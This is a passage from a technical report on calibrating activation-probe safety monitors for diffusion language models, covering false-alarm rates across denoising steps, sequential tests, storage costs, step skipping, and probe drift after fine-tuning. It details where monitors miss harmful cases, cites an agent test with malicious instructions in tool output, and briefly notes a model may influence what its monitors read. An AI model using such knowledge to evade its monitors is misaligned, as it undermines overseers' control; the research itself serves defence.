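Readings from neighbouring steps are correlated because most of the text and much of the activation stay the same. If step 10 gives no false alarm, step 11 probably won't either, and false alarms recur on the same responses. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) gives limits that hold for any kind of dependence. With $n$ readings, each with a false-alarm rate of $p$, the rate for the whole run lies between $p$ and $np$. Here, that range is 1% to 32%.

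The table shows the effect for normally distributed scores with the same correlation between every pair of steps. The last column gives the threshold, in standard deviations above the harmless average, that would flag 1% of harmless runs in total.

| Correlation between steps | Harmless runs flagged, 1% threshold at each step | Threshold for 1% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27.5% | 3.4 |
| 0.5 | 13.7% | 3.3 |
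| 0.9 | 4.1% | 2.9 |
| 1 | 1.0% | 2.3 |

Dividing the 1% false-positive rate by 32 and using the result at each step always keeps the overall rate at or below 1%, but it sets the threshold at 3.4 whatever the correlation. With a correlation of 0.9, a threshold of 2.9 would be enough and would catch harmful requests that 3.4 misses.

An engineer can avoid estimating the correlation by calibrating on whole runs. The monitor raises an alarm the first time a score crosses the threshold, so a run is flagged exactly when its highest score is above the threshold. The engineer records the highest score of each harmless calibration run and sets the threshold from those maxima. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, use a rule of this kind. If $k$ of $n$ harmless runs exceed the threshold, the false-alarm rate on new runs will average at most $\epsilon$ as long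 as

$$\frac{k+1}{n+1} \le \epsilon.$$

With 199 harmless runs and a target of 1%, at most one run may exceed the threshold.

This guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets, so a particular set can be unlucky. Gao uses a stricter standard, under which the true rate must be within the target with 95% confidence. That takes at least

$$n \ge \frac{\log 0.05}{\log(1-\alpha)}$$

harmless runs, or 29 for a target $\alpha$ of 10%, 59 for 5% and 299 for 1%. With exactly 299, the threshold has to sit at the highest score in the whole set. The count is of independent runs: ten runs with 32 readings each are still only ten. In one of Gao's experiments, only 23 independent harmless cases were available for calibration, so the monitor could not be given a valid threshold even at 10%.

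If scores on harmless text drift upwards during denoising, the engineer has to standardise the scores at each step before taking the maximum across steps. Otherwise, the maxima will all come from the last steps.

Both calibration methods assume that future runs resemble the calibration runs. Gao tested monitors on an AI agent built on Qwen2.5-7B that encountered malicious instructions in its tools' output. Each case consisted of ten attempts at the same task, and the threshold was set so that safe attempts would trigger false alarms in at most 10% of cases. On the test set, the activation monitor raised false alarms in 18.7% of cases. Gao calculates that chance alone would produce a rate this high less than 0.2% of the time, so the test cases must have differed from the calibration cases. Another monitor in the same experiment had an AUC of 0.92 over individual attempts, but with the false-alarm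 limit set to 5%, it caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt. A model may also influence what its monitors read, and calibration on ordinary runs does not account for this.

### Sequential tests

A sequential test adds up evidence from all the readings so far instead of reacting to the highest one. It tracks the ratio

$$M_t = \frac{P(z_0,\dots,z_t \mid \text{harmful})}{P(z_0,\dots,z_t \mid \text{harmless})}$$

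and raises an alarm when $M_t$ reaches $1/\alpha$, or 100 for a false-alarm rate of 1%. Over harmless runs, $M_t$ is a martingale with an average of 1. A result called Ville's inequality then limits the chance that it ever reaches $1/\alpha$ to $\alpha$, however many readings the monitor takes.

If each new score is twice as likely in a harmful run as in a harmless one, given the earlier scores, the ratio passes 100 at the seventh reading. Conditioning on the earlier scores matters in a diffusion model because a score that nearly repeats the previous one should barely change the ratio. Multiplying the ratios for individual steps as if they were independent would count the same evidence many times.

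*E-valuator* (2025), a sequential test for the scores of AI agents, therefore makes no assumption of independence. As Schirmer and colleagues describe it, the method fits a classifier at each step to the whole history of scores. If $q_t$ is the classifier's probability that the run is harmful, then

$$M_t = \frac{q_t}{1-q_t}\cdot\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}.$$

With 10% of requests harmful, the ratio reaches 100 when $q_t$ reaches 92%.

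The guarantee holds for the true ratio, but a monitor has only an estimate of it. Schirmer and colleagues compared sequential tests with a single calibrated threshold on step-by-step mathematics solutions from two left-to-right models. For one model, the test with the fixed limit $1/\alpha$ exceeded its target false-alarm rates of 5% and 10%. A second version, which sets the limit from the highest value of $M_t$ in held-out correct solutions, much like calibrating on maxima, stayed within its targets. The single threshold flagged wrong solutions about halfway through, and both sequential tests flagged them much later. On two sets of harmful conversations, the threshold caught more cases in one set and a sequential test caught more in the other.

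The scores in these experiments came from separate models that check text, not from activations. A threshold on the maximum score is the easier starting point for a diffusion monitor. A sequential test helps more when weak evidence builds up over many steps, as it might for a property of the answer. It probably helps little for a prompt label, because neighbouring scores mostly repeat each other.

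### Storage and copying

At two bytes for each of LLaDA's 4,096 components, the activations of one layer for 32 steps and 128 response positions take

$$4{,}096 \times 2 \times 32 \times 128 = 33.6 \text{ million bytes},$$

or about 34 MB. Averaging over positions at each step reduces this to 0.26 MB.

| What the monitor keeps, for one request | Size |
|---|---|
| All 32 layers, every position and step | 1.07 GB |
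| One layer, every position and step | 34 MB |
| One layer, separate masked and revealed means per step | 0.52 MB |
| One layer, one mean per step | 0.26 MB |
| One layer, a running mean over positions and steps | 8 KB |
| One score per step | 64 bytes |

A server that handles 64 requests at once would need 2.1 GB to store a single layer's activations at every position, but only 17 MB to store one mean per step. A linear monitor can discard the means once it has computed the scores. D²-Monitor has to keep them because it selects the steps for its larger probe only after the run ends.

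Capturing activations can take very little time. Gao measured the delay for one layer of a left-to-right Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. A forward pass took about 26 milliseconds, and capturing the layer added no measurable delay for a single request and 0.067% for a batch of eight. These figures exclude the time needed to run the probe. Copying more activations takes longer. HIVE copies more and has an overhead of about 10%.

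### Reading only some of the steps

If activations barely change from one step to the next, a monitor can skip some readings. Amin, Afroz and Nikolopoulos (2026), in *CAI-DLLM*, measured the change in LLaDA as it solved GSM8K problems with 256 response positions in four blocks. They divided the length of the change between neighbouring steps by the length of the earlier activation:

$$D_t = \frac{\lVert h_t - h_{t-1}\rVert}{\lVert h_{t-1}\rVert}.$$

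This drift, averaged over positions, was about 2–3% per step in layers 0 to 8 and 6–14% in layers 17 to 31. *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* reports a cosine similarity of 0.96 to 0.99 between neighbouring steps in LLaDA's final layer, measured on ten problems. If the vector's length stays the same, this is a change of 14–28%. The higher figure may come from using only the last layer, or from a run that revealed two words per pass.

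Changes in an activation add up over the steps a monitor skips. At 10% per step, an activation moves about 20% in four steps if the changes point in unrelated directions, and up to 46% if they all point the same way. At 2.5% per step, the range is 5–10%. It therefore seems that a monitor can read activations less often on a shallow layer than on a deep one.

LLaDA's outlier channel weakens that conclusion, because Amin and colleagues divide by a length that the channel inflates in the early layers. If the channel made up three quarters of the squared length and never changed, an overall drift of 2.5% would mean a 5% drift in the other channels combined. Overall drift, like cosine similarity, also doesn't measure how far a probe's score moves.

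An engineer can use the probe's own scores to decide which denoising steps to read. They can record the score at every step for a few hundred labelled runs, then remove some of the readings and recalibrate the threshold each time to keep the same false-alarm rate per run. If reading every eighth step catches as many harmful requests as reading all 32, the other readings are unnecessary.

A linear probe needs little arithmetic, so skipping steps mainly reduces activation copying and false alarms. If each reading has an independent 1% false-positive rate, four readings flag 3.9% of harmless runs, compared with 27.5% for 32 readings. Skipping steps also delays detection. With a reading every eight steps, the first reading after a signal appears at a random step comes 3.5 steps later on average.

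The monitor can take readings at uneven intervals. Amin and colleagues count a guess as settled once it stays the same for three steps in a row. They found that when the model gave its best guess a probability above 50% on the first pass, the guess usually settled after about five steps. When the probability was below 25%, settling took 30 to 50 steps. A sensible schedule might include readings at step 0, at a few early steps, and at the end of each block, when the monitor can still keep the block from the user. Late readings are needed for a property that depends on one uncertain name or number.

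### Changes to the generation settings

The number of denoising steps varies widely even for a single model. *Just on Time* (2026), a paper on stopping early, lists common settings for LLaDA and Dream that range from 3 steps for multiple-choice questions to 512 for code. If a monitor takes one reading per step, and each reading has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, it would flag 3% of harmless runs at 3 steps and 99% at 512.

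Faster samplers also vary the number of steps from one request to the next. CAI-DLLM reduced LLaDA's average number of steps on GSM8K from 256 to 114 by revealing easy words sooner. Difficult requests then take more steps than easy ones, which gives the monitor more chances to raise a false alarm, so a threshold calibrated on easy requests will flag too many difficult ones.

| Change | What it alters | What to recalibrate |
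|---|---|---|
| Number of steps | readings per run, and $r$ at each step | the threshold on the maximum, and averages for each step |
| Block size | which positions are still masked at a given $r$ | averages for masked and revealed positions, and any region boundaries |
| Reveal rule | which words appear first, and often the number of passes | the same averages, and the threshold |
| Caching | how old the activations are at each position | the averages and the threshold, then the probe if its AUC falls |
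| Model version | possibly the direction that carries the signal | the probe itself, then everything above |

The averages differ from step to step because of the progress signal that Rulli and colleagues found. Storing them by range of $r$ instead of by step avoids most of the recalibration when the number of steps changes.

D²-Monitor transferred to other settings without retraining, which suggests that the probe's weights may not need to change in most of these cases. But Liu and colleagues compared F1 scores, which do not show whether the false-alarm rate stayed where an operator had set it. Recalibrating the threshold is worth doing after any change, since it needs only harmless runs under the new settings.

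### Changes to the model

Liu and colleagues leave open how to calibrate a monitor when the model changes. Duan (2026) studied this question in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, using two left-to-right models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, but no diffusion models.

Duan trained linear probes on the last prompt position to detect four properties, then left the probes unchanged while updating the models in twelve ways. Some updates were forms of quantization, which stores the weights with fewer bits. The others were forms of LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added weights, including QLoRA, which does this on a quantized model. Duan also varied the layer and the training sample, for a total of 2,520 test cases.

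| Update | Cases where AUC fell by at least 0.05 | Cases where AUC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantization, all kinds | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged into the weights | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 53.8% | 13.8% |

The drop in AUC also depended on the property being detected. Across all updates, AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of cases for probes that detect personal information, 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for the probe that separates unsafe requests from safe ones that resemble them. Small drops in AUC could accompany larger drops in detection. For harmful requests, the median AUC fell by only 0.024, but the median share of positive cases caught at a 1% false-alarm rate fell by 10 percentage points.

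The information was usually still present after the update. In a smaller set of cases, a probe retrained on the updated model recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC, so fine-tuning had mostly moved the signal to a different direction. Duan could often correct for this without labels by running the same prompts through both models and fitting a map from the new activations to the old ones. The old probe then reads the mapped activations. This repaired all 111 cases that needed it, but the criterion was lenient for a safety monitor, since a case counted as repaired if it regained half of the lost AUC or rose above 0.70.

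If diffusion models behave similarly, quantizing LLaDA would require a quick check, and fine-tuning it would require a full test of every probe. Fitting the map would need one change, because two versions of LLaDA soon write different text for the same prompt, so their activations at step 20 would differ even if both encoded information in the same way. An engineer would have to save partly filled responses covering the whole range of $r$ and run both versions on the same ones. A probe trained on LLaDA can't be applied directly to LLaDA 2.0 mini, which has a different architecture and activation vectors with about half as many entries. An engineer could fit a map between the two vector sizes, but training a new probe is simpler.
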